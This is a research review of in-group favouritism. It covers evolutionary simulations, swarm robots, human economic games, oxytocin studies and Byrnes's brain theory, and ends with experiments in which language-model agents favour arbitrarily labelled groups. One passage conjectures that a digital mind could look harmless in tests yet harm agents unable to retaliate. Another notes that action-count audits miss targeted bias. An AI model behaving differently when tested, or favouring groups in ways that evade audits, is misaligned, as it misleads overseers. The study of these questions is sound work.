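The result also depends on small neighbourhoods. If each agent deals with 16 neighbours instead of four, egoists become about as common as ethnocentrics. If agents deal with four random partners each round, egoists make up about 86% of the population and ethnocentrics about 10%. Programs on a network can usually contact any other program, so by default they are closer to the random case. A company with thousands of copies of one model working mostly with each other would more closely resemble the grid.

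Even then, the model would apply to digital minds only if the agents that received more help were copied more often, and if the copies kept the habits of the agents they were copied from. In animals, that link arises naturally, but the owner of a software agent decides how many copies to run. An owner who runs more copies of whichever agents complete the most work might create the link unintentionally, since an agent that gets help from its fellow copies may well complete more work.

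### Robots that form groups without tags

Agents can also become partial to a group even when they have no tags. Engineers usually build robot swarms so that every robot cooperates equally with all the others. Miletitch and Raviv (2026), in *Emergent in-group bias*, gave simulated foraging robots a memory of past dealings with each partner and a willingness to interact with that partner that rose or fell with experience. The robots had no group markers, but in-group bias still emerged across different memory sizes, group sizes and distributions of food.

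In an earlier version of the work, *First Steps Toward a Swarm Robotics Model of Self-Domestication and Language Evolution*, Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues simulated 50 small robots in an arena ten metres square. Half of them carried food items back to one nest and half to another, but no robot could tell which nest another robot came from. Whenever two robots met, they could play a naming game, in which one sent the other a word. If the listener already knew the word, both won and discarded their other words. Otherwise, both lost and the listener added the word to its list.

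Each robot's willingness to play with each of the others was a probability, which started at a value the researchers had set. With each game it shifted towards the share of games the pair had won, and after ten games it equalled that share. A pair that had won nine games out of ten, for example, would play at 90% of their meetings. When a pair did not play, the listener "attacked", which sent the speaker back to its nest.

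Robots from the same nest met more often, so they soon settled on a common word, won their games and grew more willing to play with each other. Robots from different nests had often settled on different words, so they lost their games with each other and became less willing to play, which left them fewer chances to agree on a word. The split came from geography and habit, and each robot judged its partners purely on how their past games had gone.

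In the terms used for people, this is a history effect with no label effect. The division is also fairly mild. Cambier and colleagues note that willingness within and between nests might converge in the long run, because the whole swarm can eventually agree on one word. The researchers had programmed robots to attack whenever they declined a game, so the unprogrammed part was which robots attacked which.

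Koster, Duenez-Guzman and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, also report group bias in artificial agents that begin as blank slates. This fits theories that trace the bias to general-purpose learning rather than an evolved readiness for it. If these theories are right, designers could leave out every circuit for tribal loyalty and a brain-inspired mind could still develop favouritism, as long as it learned from experience and met some partners more than others.

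### Helping where help is likely to come back

The robots learned whom to deal with by trial and error. People often have to decide before they have dealt with the other person, and the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that they then use group membership to judge who will reciprocate. His theory, bounded generalized reciprocity, starts from the observation that people often don't repay the person who helped them. Someone who helps a colleague move house may later get help from a different colleague. He called this reciprocity generalized because the return can come from anyone in the group, and bounded because people do not expect it from outside.

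A person who sees groups this way has a selfish reason to be generous inside them. Helping another member protects one's reputation in the group, and refusing to help puts it at risk. Helping an outsider does not protect that reputation. This behavior looks like loyalty, but it requires no affection for the group and no dislike of anyone else.

Tajfel's boys may have reasoned like this without putting it into words. Each boy would receive whatever the other boys awarded him. A boy in the Klee group who expected the other members to favor their own group therefore had some reason to favor it too.

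The main rival is social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner developed from the Bristol results. On their account, people see their group as part of who they are and favour it because its standing reflects on them. To tell the theories apart, experimenters vary whether the partner knows the participant's group. Under common knowledge, both partners know each other's group, and each knows that the other knows. Under unilateral knowledge, the participant knows that the partner is a fellow member, but the partner does not know the participant's group.

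People who favour their group because they identify with it should do so even when their partner doesn't know that the two share a group. If they favour it because they expect a return, the favouritism should disappear in that case, because a partner who takes them for a stranger has no special reason to treat them well and won't think less of them for being stingy to a fellow member.

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, combined the results of many experiments in which people could give up something to benefit someone else. Overall, people cooperated 0.32 standard deviations more with their own group than with outsiders. If generosity follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about a fellow member is more generous than one about an outsider roughly 59% of the time. With no favouritism, it would be 50%.

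The results mostly support Yamagishi. Favouritism was stronger under common knowledge than under unilateral knowledge. It was also much stronger in social dilemmas, where each person's payoff depends on what the others do (0.42), than in settings such as the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has to accept it (0.19). Favouritism was also stronger when both sides chose at the same time than when they took turns. Expectations would also explain this difference, because a person who moves second has already seen how the partner behaved and does not need to guess from a label.

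People still show some favouritism in dictator games (0.19), though roughly speaking it is less than half of what they show in social dilemmas, where players depend on one another. A dictator gets nothing back from the recipient, so a strict version of the expected-return theory has difficulty explaining any favouritism there. An agent that cared only about returns, and knew for certain that none would come, should not favour its own group at all. Perhaps people carry over a habit from everyday life, where somebody usually finds out who was generous, or perhaps they identify with the group a little.

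### Whether people harm outsiders when they need not

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* concludes that people discriminate because they favour their own group, not because they want to put outsiders down. Earlier experiments with the peaceful-option game, where players can help their team without hurting the other one, had suggested the same.

In *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* (Weisel, 2015), 144 students in Jerusalem played both that game and a friendlier version, in which the pool that normally takes money from the other team paid both teams instead. Helping the other team therefore cost nothing extra, so a player who chose the pool that paid only their own team had deliberately left the other team with nothing.

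In the formula with weights α and γ, preferring the harmful pool in one game and avoiding the generous pool in the other are both signs of a negative γ. Weisel found that people were fairly consistent across the two games. The correlation between harming in one and withholding help in the other was 0.48 for those who played the harmful game first and 0.72 for those who played the friendlier one first.

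Being consistent did not make people equally willing to do both. Weisel describes an earlier study with Robert Böhm in which ill will towards the other group was an important motive for withholding help, especially if the groups were on bad terms, but a weaker motive for doing damage. This matches the reluctance that Brewer reported in minimal groups, which the formula cannot represent.

The order of the games also mattered. Students who first had the chance to help the other team put less into the harmful pool than students who played the harmful game first. Having the chance to harm first did not make students less helpful later. Most of the reduction in harm came from the 79 students whom a separate test had classed as prosocial, meaning that they usually chose what was best for both parties. Caring strongly about one's own team was associated with ill will towards the other only among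 students who played the harmful game first. The students were strangers in teams named after shapes, so the effect may be weaker between real enemies.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*. They suspected that players in the peaceful-option game hold back because the other team could hurt them in return. So they gave some teams of three the power to harm a team that had no means of hitting back. Each member of a powerful team got 30 units of money in each of six rounds and could keep them or put them into three projects:

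| Project | Effect of one unit on the player's own team | Effect on the defenceless team |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two units, shared equally | None |
| B | Two units, shared equally | Loses one unit |
| C | Nothing | Loses one unit |

Project A helped the team as much as project B did, so players had no need to harm the other team. They still put about 5 units into B and 1 into C, compared with 9 into A. Between 30% and 40% of the units they did not keep went to projects that harmed the other team.

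Some of this may not be hostility. A player who did not care about the other team would have had no reason to prefer project A to project B, and might have divided money between them. But when Cacault and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, 17 of the 33 who had used project B said they wanted to harm the other group, mostly while benefiting their own. Indifference cannot explain the use of project C, which costs the player money and benefits nobody. Of the 48 people who could use it, 18 did so at least once. Eleven of those 18 said they meant to do harm, and a few others were only trying it out.

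Powerful teams contributed about 21% more in total, including harmful contributions, than ordinary teams that had only project A. The gap was widest in the last three rounds, when cooperation in the ordinary teams was declining. Cacault and colleagues take this as evidence for the theory that aggression sustains cooperation within groups. The evidence is fairly weak, because the overall difference was only borderline statistically significant and part of the extra money went into harming the other team.

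The two sets of experiments are consistent with each other if fear of retaliation helps keep people peaceful. Most people would rather help their group without hurting anyone, but a substantial minority will hurt outsiders for no gain, and they behave better when the outsiders can retaliate. A digital mind that had learned or inherited human habits might therefore look harmless in tests against equals but harm agents or people who could not retaliate. This is a conjecture from one experiment with Swiss students, but it would be easy to test.

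### Forged tags and complete records

People cannot easily fake an accent or look up a stranger's full history, but software could easily do the equivalent of both. A program can send any name unless something checks it, and a platform can log every transaction. Under these conditions, explanations of in-group cooperation based on inherited tags lead to different predictions from those based on expected returns.

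If an egoist on Hammond and Axelrod's grid copies the colour of the ethnocentric agent next to it, the ethnocentric agent helps all four of its neighbours, as a humanitarian would. Its chance of reproducing drops from 18% to 17%, while the egoist's rises from 12% to 15%. The ethnocentric agent is still ahead, but if each act of help took two percentage points from the helper instead of the standard one, it would fall behind, with 13% to the egoist's 15%. Biologists call a visible trait whose bearers help one another a "green beard", and its weakness is that a cheat can display the trait without helping. Where forging is easy, inherited favouritism should therefore stop being an advantage. Cooperation should last only where the recipient of help gains well over twice what the helper loses and copies deal mostly with close copies of themselves.

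A related simulation gives some support. Humanitarians overtake ethnocentrics when an offspring's colour mutates 30% of the time, which makes colour a much weaker indicator of family.

Complete records of descent would replace broad, colour-based favouritism with a narrower kind that is harder to exploit. If some agents on the grid can read a neighbour's ancestry directly and help only relatives, they grow to about 76% of the population, and ethnocentrics make up 16%. When agents meet random partners instead of neighbours, kin-helpers do about as well as egoists, while ethnocentrics do badly. For digital minds, the natural group to favour would be the lineage, which a cryptographic signature could prove.

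If favouritism rests on expected returns, a forged tag no longer indicates who will reciprocate or whose good opinion is worth having, so an agent that reasons about returns should ignore it. People might be slower to adjust, since they show favouritism even in dictator games, where the recipient cannot reciprocate. Agents would probably look for tags that are hard to forge and favour whoever carries one.

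A complete record of conduct would make most tags unnecessary. An agent that can look up how a stranger has treated others does not need to guess from a group name, and an outsider with a good record is a better partner than a fellow member with a bad one. The robots suggest that records have limits, since each robot remembered its own dealings and the swarm still divided because robots from different nests kept failing to understand each other. A record that shows only success or failure would count these misunderstandings as bad conduct. Records shared across groups might help if they also showed why a deal had failed.

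An experimenter could separate the two explanations by giving an agent accurate records of other agents' descent and conduct, then asking it to help either a close copy of itself that has often cheated or an unrelated agent that never has. An agent shaped by selection for helping kin would choose the copy, at least if it gave up little by helping, while an agent that expected help in return would choose the unrelated one.

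## What a brain-inspired mind would inherit

Whether a designer who copies part of a brain also copies its group bias depends on where in the brain the bias arises and how much of it people learn. The bias also has several components. *Intergroup conflict* (De Dreu and Triki, 2022) lists five things that affect whether someone joins a fight: the spoils, the status it earns among one's own side, concern for that side, concern or ill will towards the other, and the expectation of being attacked. A mind with the full human pattern would have to sort others into sides, care about its own side, react to threats, learn who its allies are and expect favours in return. Some of these probably depend on innate circuits, but others may need only memory and some practice.

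### Sorting others into sides

People notice a stranger's race so quickly that psychologists once thought doing so was unavoidable. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) suspected that the brain tracks alliances and uses race only where race predicts who sides with whom. For *Can race be erased?*, they showed participants photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams, along with remarks from an argument between the teams. Each team had two black and two white members. Participants then took a surprise test of who had said what.

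Their mistakes showed how they had sorted the speakers. Someone who thinks in terms of teams will tend to credit a remark to the wrong member of the right team. A random guess among the seven wrong speakers would pick a teammate of the actual speaker three times in seven, so a higher rate means the participant had sorted by team. The same calculation can show whether the participant had sorted by race.

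When only the remarks revealed who was on which team, participants sorted strongly by race and weakly by team. When the teams also wore different colours, sorting by team rose sharply and sorting by race fell. Less than four minutes' exposure to the teams had weakened a lifelong habit of sorting people by race. Sorting by sex weakened much less. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby later got similar results with groups that cooperated peacefully, even when the groups wore no distinguishing colours (*The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, 2014).

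Both teams conclude that evolution has given people a specialised system for detecting alliances. The results fit that idea, but a general-purpose learner would also attend to whichever cue best predicts who agrees with whom, and it might keep sorting people by sex because sex predicts so much else. The experiments show convincingly that people can redraw group boundaries within minutes.

Brain imaging also suggests that in-group boundaries are flexible. In *The Neural Substrates of In-Group Bias*, Van Bavel, Packer and Cunningham (2008) assigned people to mixed-race teams and then showed them faces from both teams. The amygdala, a region often associated with fear, responded more to teammates than to opponents, whatever their race. It seems to respond to people who matter at the moment, whether or not they are dangerous.

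### Oxytocin and care for the group

Research on the chemistry of group loyalty has focused on oxytocin, a hormone and signalling molecule that the hypothalamus produces. In *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010), Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported three double-blind experiments in which men took oxytocin or a placebo as a nasal spray, then made decisions that affected how much money they, their own group and a rival group would get.

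One of the tasks was the peaceful-option game described earlier. According to *Economic games and social neuroscience methods*, men who took oxytocin trusted and helped their own group more but were no more hateful or distrustful towards the rivals. A follow-up suggested that oxytocin can also make people refuse to cooperate with rivals when vulnerable members of their own group need protection.

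In *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011), De Dreu, Greer and colleagues studied oxytocin's effect on attitudes rather than on choices about money. Across five experiments, 280 Dutch men took an oxytocin spray or a placebo. The tests measured how readily the men associated Dutch, German and Arab names with good or bad words, and how much they attributed uniquely human emotions to each group. Two of the experiments asked whether they would sacrifice one person to save several. Scientific American's *The Prejudice Hormone* reports that men on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a Dutchman than a German or an Arab. De Dreu and colleagues concluded that oxytocin mainly increases favouritism towards the in-group and, to a lesser extent, makes people think worse of outsiders.

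A later review, *Oxytocin has ‘tend-and-defend’ functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates*, drops the second part of that conclusion. It holds that oxytocin makes people care more about their own group without changing their concern for outsiders. In the formula, that means a higher weight α and the same γ.

Even this could lead to more harm, because caring more about its own group can make an agent harm outsiders even if it cares about outsiders as much as before. In the earlier table, an agent with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 chose an act that helped its group and harmed outsiders. With α = 0.4 and the same γ, the act would have been worth −2 + 2.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the agent would have declined.

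Other experiments found different effects. The introduction to *Oxytocin increases liking for a country's people and national flag* cites one in which oxytocin increased empathy for outsiders' pain, and another in which it increased cooperation with both in-group and out-group members when the groups were not competing. In *Endogenous Oxytocin Release Eliminates In-Group Bias in Monetary Transfers With Perspective-Taking*, bias disappeared when people's bodies released oxytocin and they also took the other person's perspective.

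Many of these disagreements may be due to chance. Walum, Waldman and Young (2016), in *Statistical and Methodological Considerations for the Interpretation of Intranasal Oxytocin Studies*, calculated that such studies usually have too few participants and that most of their published positive findings are probably false. Declerck and colleagues (2020), in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, gave 677 men either the spray or a placebo and did not reproduce a famous earlier finding that oxytocin increases trust. The experiment did not involve rival groups, but its result is a good reason to be cautious about small studies that did.

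*Intranasal oxytocin interacts with testosterone reactivity to modulate parochial altruism* (Cherki, Winter and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the larger tests with rival groups. Unusually, half of the 204 participants were women. Pairs competed over 30 rounds. Each player could keep two units of money or invest them, and the pair with more investors won five units per member. Men whose testosterone rose were more willing to invest, but oxytocin greatly weakened this link. Women showed no clear link between testosterone and investing.

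The difference between the sexes corresponded to an odds ratio of 5.11, but the sample was only large enough to detect ratios above 6.71 reliably. Cherki and colleagues also did not preregister their predictions, so their result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it. Oxytocin probably plays some role in caring about other people, but the evidence that it determines who counts as part of the group is weak.

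### Threat and rivalry

Testosterone is the other hormone researchers often connect with group conflict. Diekhof, Wittmer and Reimers (2014), in *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?*, had 50 male football fans respond to offers to split ten points. If a man rejected an offer, both sides got nothing. The offers supposedly came from fans of his own team, a team he felt neutral about, an unknown cricket team and the team he hated most. The men rejected more offers from groups that were more distant or disliked.

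The men then played again, this time with a prize for the group that did best. Rejections of fair offers from cricket fans and the hated team increased more among men with high testosterone. But rejecting outsiders' offers now helped a man's own group win, because it kept the other groups' points down. The men with high testosterone may have been more competitive, or quicker to understand the contest, without being more hostile.

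Some researchers see group aggression as an impulse that people normally restrain. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals* (De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden, 2015), 95 participants put an average of €4.30 out of €10 into a pool that did not harm the rival team and €2.11 into one that did. A tiring attention task, naming the ink colour of words like "blue" printed in red, increased contributions to the harmful pool and left those to the harmless pool about the same.

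De Dreu and colleagues suggest that older brain circuits, below the cortex, produce the aggression when self-control is low. Their own timing data give this little support, because decision speed was unrelated to how much people put into the harmful pool, although those who decided quickly kept less for themselves. Hagger and colleagues (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, found almost no evidence across 23 laboratories that a tiring task reduces self-control afterwards. Even an impulsive response need not be innate, since well-practised habits are also fast.

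### What appears early and what varies

Infants favor some people over others long before anyone could teach them about nations or teams. *The native language of social cognition* (Kinzler, Dupoux and Spelke, 2007) found that ten-month-olds in the United States and France preferred to take a toy from someone who had spoken their native language. Babies learn that language from the people around them, so they must learn which language to prefer, but the readiness to treat language as a social cue could still be innate.

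Infants' preference for own-race faces appears even earlier, and it also depends on experience. Bar-Haim and colleagues (2006), in *Nature and Nurture in Own-Race Face Processing*, showed faces to three-month-olds. White infants in Israel looked longer at white faces, and black infants in Ethiopia looked longer at black ones. Infants of Ethiopian origin in Israel, who saw people of both races regularly, showed no preference. Looking longer at faces of a familiar race is also very different from favouring a group.

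Claims of early hostility are weaker still. *Not Like Me = Bad* (Hamlin and colleagues, 2013) reported that infants of nine and 14 months preferred puppets that harmed a puppet whose taste in food differed from the infant's own. But *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025) could not reproduce the simpler finding that this kind of research builds on, that infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. Of 567 infants in 37 laboratories, almost exactly half chose the helper.

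Researchers have found favouritism among adults everywhere they have looked for it, including in the 20 countries of the laboratory study described earlier. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) found that people generally trusted compatriots more than foreigners. People everywhere also became more trusting and cooperative when their reputation was at stake. Favouritism was stronger in some societies than in others, and differences in religiosity, material security and disease risk did not explain why.

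An experiment on rats separates the wish to help from the choice of whom to help better than any of the human studies. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Bartal et al., 2014) tested whether rats would free a trapped stranger. Rats normally freed strangers of their own strain. But white rats raised from birth with a black-and-white strain freed strangers of that strain and did not free other white rats. They had never learned to treat their own strain as friends, and sharing genes with it did not lead them to help.

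### Byrnes's two systems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a theory of the brain that could explain this combination of innate care and learned boundaries. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns about the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits that make some things feel good, such as eating when hungry, and others feel bad, such as being in pain.

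The steering subsystem has no concept of a friend's promotion or a rival's defeat, because the cortex learns such concepts during life. Byrnes therefore has to explain how innate circuits could react to them. He proposes the following steps:

1. Simple detectors in the brainstem respond to a face, a voice or a way of walking, and signal that another person is present. Through learning, merely thinking of a person comes to trigger the same signal.
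2. For a fraction of a second, the brain stops attending to its own bodily feelings. Whatever feelings the cortex represents at that moment are its guess about the other person's.
3. The steering subsystem reads that guess as pleasure or displeasure, using connections that the brain has learned from its own feelings.
4. An internal setting marks the other person as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure feels good and an enemy's feels bad. The reaction is stronger when the person seems important.

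In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the results into four kinds of reward. "Sympathy Reward" makes people want their friends to be happy, and "Approval Reward" makes them want their friends to think well of them. "Schadenfreude Reward" makes them enjoy an enemy's suffering, and "Provocation Reward" makes them want to pick fights with enemies. Sympathy can also fail without hatred, for instance if someone sees another person as a sort of machine. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people have a motive to see the sufferer as an enemy or as less than human.

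The circuit's friend-or-enemy setting applies to whichever individual a person has in mind, and no part of the circuit represents a group. Byrnes thinks experience adjusts the setting. If someone brings food to a hungry person, for example, the hungry person's setting for them probably moves a little towards "friend". Because the brain generalises, several bad encounters with people who wear the same badge could make the badge a sign of an enemy. On this account, people inherit the ability to have friends and enemies, but they learn from experience which groups to see as which.

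Byrnes says he is less sure of the later steps and calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative. He attributes most of what sets the friend-or-enemy switch to other, unidentified circuits, although this is the most important part for group bias. There is also less evidence for spite than for compassion. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats go out of their way to help other rats, but he could not find evidence either way on whether they go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

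### The case against an innate group drive

People who reject the idea of an innate group drive can accept nearly all of this. Humans may have innate drives to care for companions, seek approval and fight back when attacked, but none that concerns groups as such. If a child with those drives grows up with one family, one language and one set of neighbours, familiar people will mostly treat the child kindly, and favouritism could then follow from ordinary learning. The blank-slate agents and foraging robots described earlier developed group bias with even less built in.

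Universal favouritism is at most weak evidence against this view, because the relevant experience is universal too. Every society has families, and every child depends on some people far more than on others. Children old enough to be tested in minimal groups have usually seen games with sides, and the boys in Tajfel's experiments had spent years in schools with many teams.

Hormone studies also do not settle whether group bias is innate. Learned preferences work through the brain's chemistry too, so a drug might strengthen a loyalty that a person had learned, such as loyalty to a football club. To show that group bias is innate, researchers would need to find that it develops without the experiences that could teach it, and no study of humans has shown this.

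Expectations also explain much of in-group bias. In Yamagishi's theory of bounded generalized reciprocity, people favor members of their group because they expect favorable treatment from the group in return. Forming that expectation requires memory and prediction, which any capable learner has, but no special feeling for the group.

The favouritism that remains in dictator games counts against this case, unless it is a habit carried over from daily life. Chimpanzee violence is harder to explain away, because chimpanzees attack neighbouring groups without schools, stories or flags, though young males can still learn from older ones.

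Humans probably inherit circuits for caring about companions and reacting to threats, but they learn where the group's boundaries are. Much of the remaining favouritism reflects what they expect from others. The evidence is weakest for an innate drive to harm outsiders as a group.

### Three designs under three explanations

Designers could copy some parts of this mixture without the others, so the table compares an emulation, a mind that copies only the cortex-like learning system, and a mind that adds human-like social drives to that system. Every entry is an inference, made as if the explanation in its row were the whole truth.

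| If group bias is | An emulation would inherit | A mind with only cortex-like learning would inherit | A mind with learning and social drives would inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innate drive | The drive and the person's existing loyalties | No group drive, though it might use groups to reach other goals | The drive, if the designers copied the right circuits, but no loyalties yet |
| A learned habit | The person's habits, which new experience could weaken | The ability to learn the habit, but not the habit itself | The same ability, perhaps with faster learning because approval is rewarding |
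| A strategic expectation | The person's beliefs about who returns favours | The ability to form such beliefs from its own dealings | The same ability, with approval as one more return to seek |

Every explanation implies that a faithful emulation would start out biased. They differ only on how long the bias would last. Beliefs about who returns favours could change as soon as the emulation saw reliable records. Habits would take longer to change, and a drive might keep producing bias in favour of new groups. An emulation that reproduced the wiring between neurons but left out hormones might lose some of the person's capacity for attachment, because oxytocin also acts by diffusing through the brain.

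The mind with only cortex-like learning starts out with no loyalties. It would still need some kind of goals, which in Byrnes's theory come from the steering subsystem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes assumes that a brain-like system without suitable social drives would be a "ruthless sociopath". Such a mind would have α and γ at zero, so it would be unbiased only because it cared about nobody. It could still favour a group that helped it in return, and training on human text might teach it to imitate people's loyalties.

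If designers add social drives, the mind's sympathies depend heavily on what its detectors classify as a person. Human detectors respond to faces and voices, which most software lacks. A mind with close copies of these detectors might sympathise with the people it talks to and feel nothing for other programs, including copies of itself. Byrnes points out that designers could choose whose approval such a mind wants, so a company could in principle make it care only about the opinions of the company's staff. He would leave out the two hostile rewards.

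Copying human drives would not guarantee human behaviour. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* argues that a mind's values would come from both its drives and its experience, and that an artificial mind is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Two minds with identical drives could therefore end up with different friends and enemies, as the rats did.

Experiments on such minds could separate the explanations more cleanly than experiments on people:

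- **A first group label.** Researchers could raise a mind that has never encountered groups and then give it an arbitrary label. If it immediately made sacrifices for others with the same label, that would point to an innate drive. A habit would need practice first, and an expectation would need some reason to think that fellow members return favours.
- **Help that cannot be returned.** The mind could choose whether to help a fellow member who will never learn what group it belongs to or what it did. Favouritism based purely on expected returns should vanish, provided the mind believes what it has been told. A drive or a habit should survive.
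- **A copy without the drive.** Researchers could run two copies of the same mind and switch off the social drives in one. If both went on favouring their group equally over a long period, the drives were not needed. A brief test would not be enough, because in Byrnes's account the brain unlearns a desire only after it stops leading to reward, so favouritism that depended on the drives would take some time to fade.

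## Language-model agents sorted into arbitrary groups

Researchers have assigned arbitrary group labels to language-model agents in thousands of simulated societies, an experiment nobody can yet run on brain-inspired minds. The agents often favour their own group. Researchers disagree about whether the models learned this bias from human text or mainly copy other agents' behaviour.

In an early large study, *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", then used another program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the models that could simply continue the text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". For sentences that people had written on the web, the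 figures were 68% and 70%.

Training data affected the bias. After Hu and colleagues trained some of the models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats, the two figures rose to 361% and 550%. Removing the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from one small model's training tweets brought its bias back to about where it had started. Models trained to follow instructions and satisfy users were generally less biased. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in Chinese, where instruction training often narrowed the gap in sentiment but had less effect on toxic language.

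This is good evidence that a model can learn the language of "us and them" from text. But "they" doesn't necessarily refer to a rival group, and writing an unkind sentence is not the same as treating somebody badly.

### Twenty agents and 500 turns

Lee (2026), in *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, tested how models act. Each simulation had 20 agents running on the same model, ten in a group called Kappa and ten in a group called Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, criticise it, gossip to it about a third agent or stay neutral.

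Every agent had a trust score for every other agent, from 0 to 1, which started at 0.5. A compliment raised the two agents' trust in each other by 0.15, and cooperation raised it by 0.20. A neutral response changed nothing. Lee ran six small open models, 20 times each, under three conditions:

- **Hidden labels.** Agents did not see which group their partner belonged to. On average, they trusted both groups equally, to within 0.008.
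- **Visible labels.** Agents trusted their own group more in all six models. The gap ranged from 0.014 for OLMo to 0.100 for Qwen3.
- **Visible labels with scarcity.** An agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The gap did not grow significantly in any model, and in Qwen3 it shrank to 0.062.

The scarcity result is only weak evidence against realistic conflict theory, because the agents had few chances to be generous but were not competing with the other group for anything. Limiting the biggest favours also makes any trust gap grow more slowly.

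Two consecutive turns by one Qwen3 agent show how the gap arises. The agent was a Kappa whose instructions described it as "diplomatic and fair", and it trusted its two partners, a Tilon and another Kappa, equally at 0.50. It greeted the Tilon neutrally and complimented the other Kappa. Trust between the two Kappas rose to 0.65, while trust between the agent and the Tilon stayed at 0.50.

Most pairs of turns were less lopsided than this. On average, a meeting between two Qwen3 agents raised trust by 0.054 more if they belonged to the same group. Twenty agents form 190 possible pairs, so each pair met about 2.6 times in 500 turns, and the differences would add up to 0.14. The actual gap was somewhat smaller, probably because trust scores cannot exceed 1. Agents also saw their trust scores before each choice, so an early difference could influence later choices, and the gap was still growing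 when the simulations ended. Its final size depends a good deal on Lee's scoring rules and on when the simulation stops, so the difference per meeting is a better measure of how the models behave.

An auditor who counted only types of action, without checking who received them, could easily miss this bias. When labels became visible, the share of each action in the LLaMA model's choices changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, yet the model complimented its own group about 12 points more often than the other. Suppose an agent compliments 85% of everyone it meets, then switches to 91% of its own group and 79% of outsiders. Compliments would still make up about 85% of its recorded actions.

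When labels were visible, the six models withheld kindness from outsiders but none criticised or gossiped more, as Brewer's account of human favouritism predicts. In separate runs, Lee told the agents that their groups were competing. The trust gap was smaller in four of the six models, but Qwen3 began to gossip, mostly to outsiders.

Lee also recorded the reasons agents gave for their choices. When labels were visible, 7% to 31% of these reasons named a group. One Qwen3 agent justified a neutral response with "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction", although its instructions described no rivalry. The agent had apparently supplied the rivalry from its general knowledge of groups. Models' stated reasons are not always the real causes of their behavior, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

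### When generosity has a cost

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested agents that had to give something up to be generous, which Lee's agents did not. The study used fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models in about 4,400 small societies.

A standard society had eight agents, split into two groups of four with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It kept a log of what it had given and received, with everybody's group marked. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, each with no memory of the others.

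Chen used two versions of the task. In one, the agent splits ten points between a fellow group member and an outsider and can keep none. In the other, it may keep as many as it likes. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the fellow member minus the points given to the outsider. The label effect is the favouritism of agents that see the group labels but have no log, and the history effect is how much the log adds to that favouritism.

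The results for gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, show the difference that a cost makes:

| gpt-4.1-mini | Costless task | Costly task |
|---|---|---|
| Label effect | 6.23 points | 1.84 points |
| History effect | 0.42 points | 3.77 points |

In the costless task, seeing the labels alone produced a split of roughly eight points to two, and ten rounds of experience added almost nothing. But in the costly task, experience added twice as much favouritism as the labels did.

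Part of the change is arithmetic, because an agent that keeps points has fewer to divide unequally. Without a log, the model kept roughly four points, and its favouritism of 1.84 was about 30% of what it gave away, compared with 62% in the task where giving did not reduce its own points. With a log, it kept fewer than three points, and its favouritism was about 5.6, or at least 56% of what it gave away. As a share of points given, the label effect halved when giving reduced the model's own points, a smaller drop than in raw points, and adding the log then restored most of the bias.

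The prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way, and Chen suspects that this leads the model to act out group membership. When Chen deleted that statement, the share of splits that gave everything to one side fell from more than half to a quarter. When agents could keep points, such splits disappeared. People's favouritism also persists when it reduces their own reward, as Turner's variant showed.

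Most of the OpenAI models show this pattern. In the costless task, 12 of the 15 had a label effect above three points, and it shrank in all 12 when giving had a cost, typically from about six points to about two. The history effect in the costly task was clearly positive in 13 models and reached about 3.5 to 8 points in 11. It grew with the number of rounds, reaching its ceiling after two rounds in two of the newer models but still increasing after ten in some others.

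Experience also affected how agents treated strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers who had group labels but had not yet dealt with anyone. The log increased gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism between the newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as it increased favouritism between familiar agents. An agent that has seen members of a group favour each other is apparently ready to favour any member of that group, including one with no history.

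### New names and invented histories

Agents went on favouring their own group when Chen hid the labels after the ten rounds, but they still knew each other's names and could tell from their logs which group each name belonged to. To test whether the favouritism depended on the names, Chen gave the two candidates new ones and left the logs unchanged. Favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When labels were visible, new names made almost no difference in 11 models and little in the others. An agent needed either a label or a familiar name to connect a candidate with what it had seen.

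Chen then replaced the ten live rounds with invented ones to fully control the agents' experience. The table shows favouritism in the costly task for five of the models, with labels hidden. Negative numbers mean the outsider received more.

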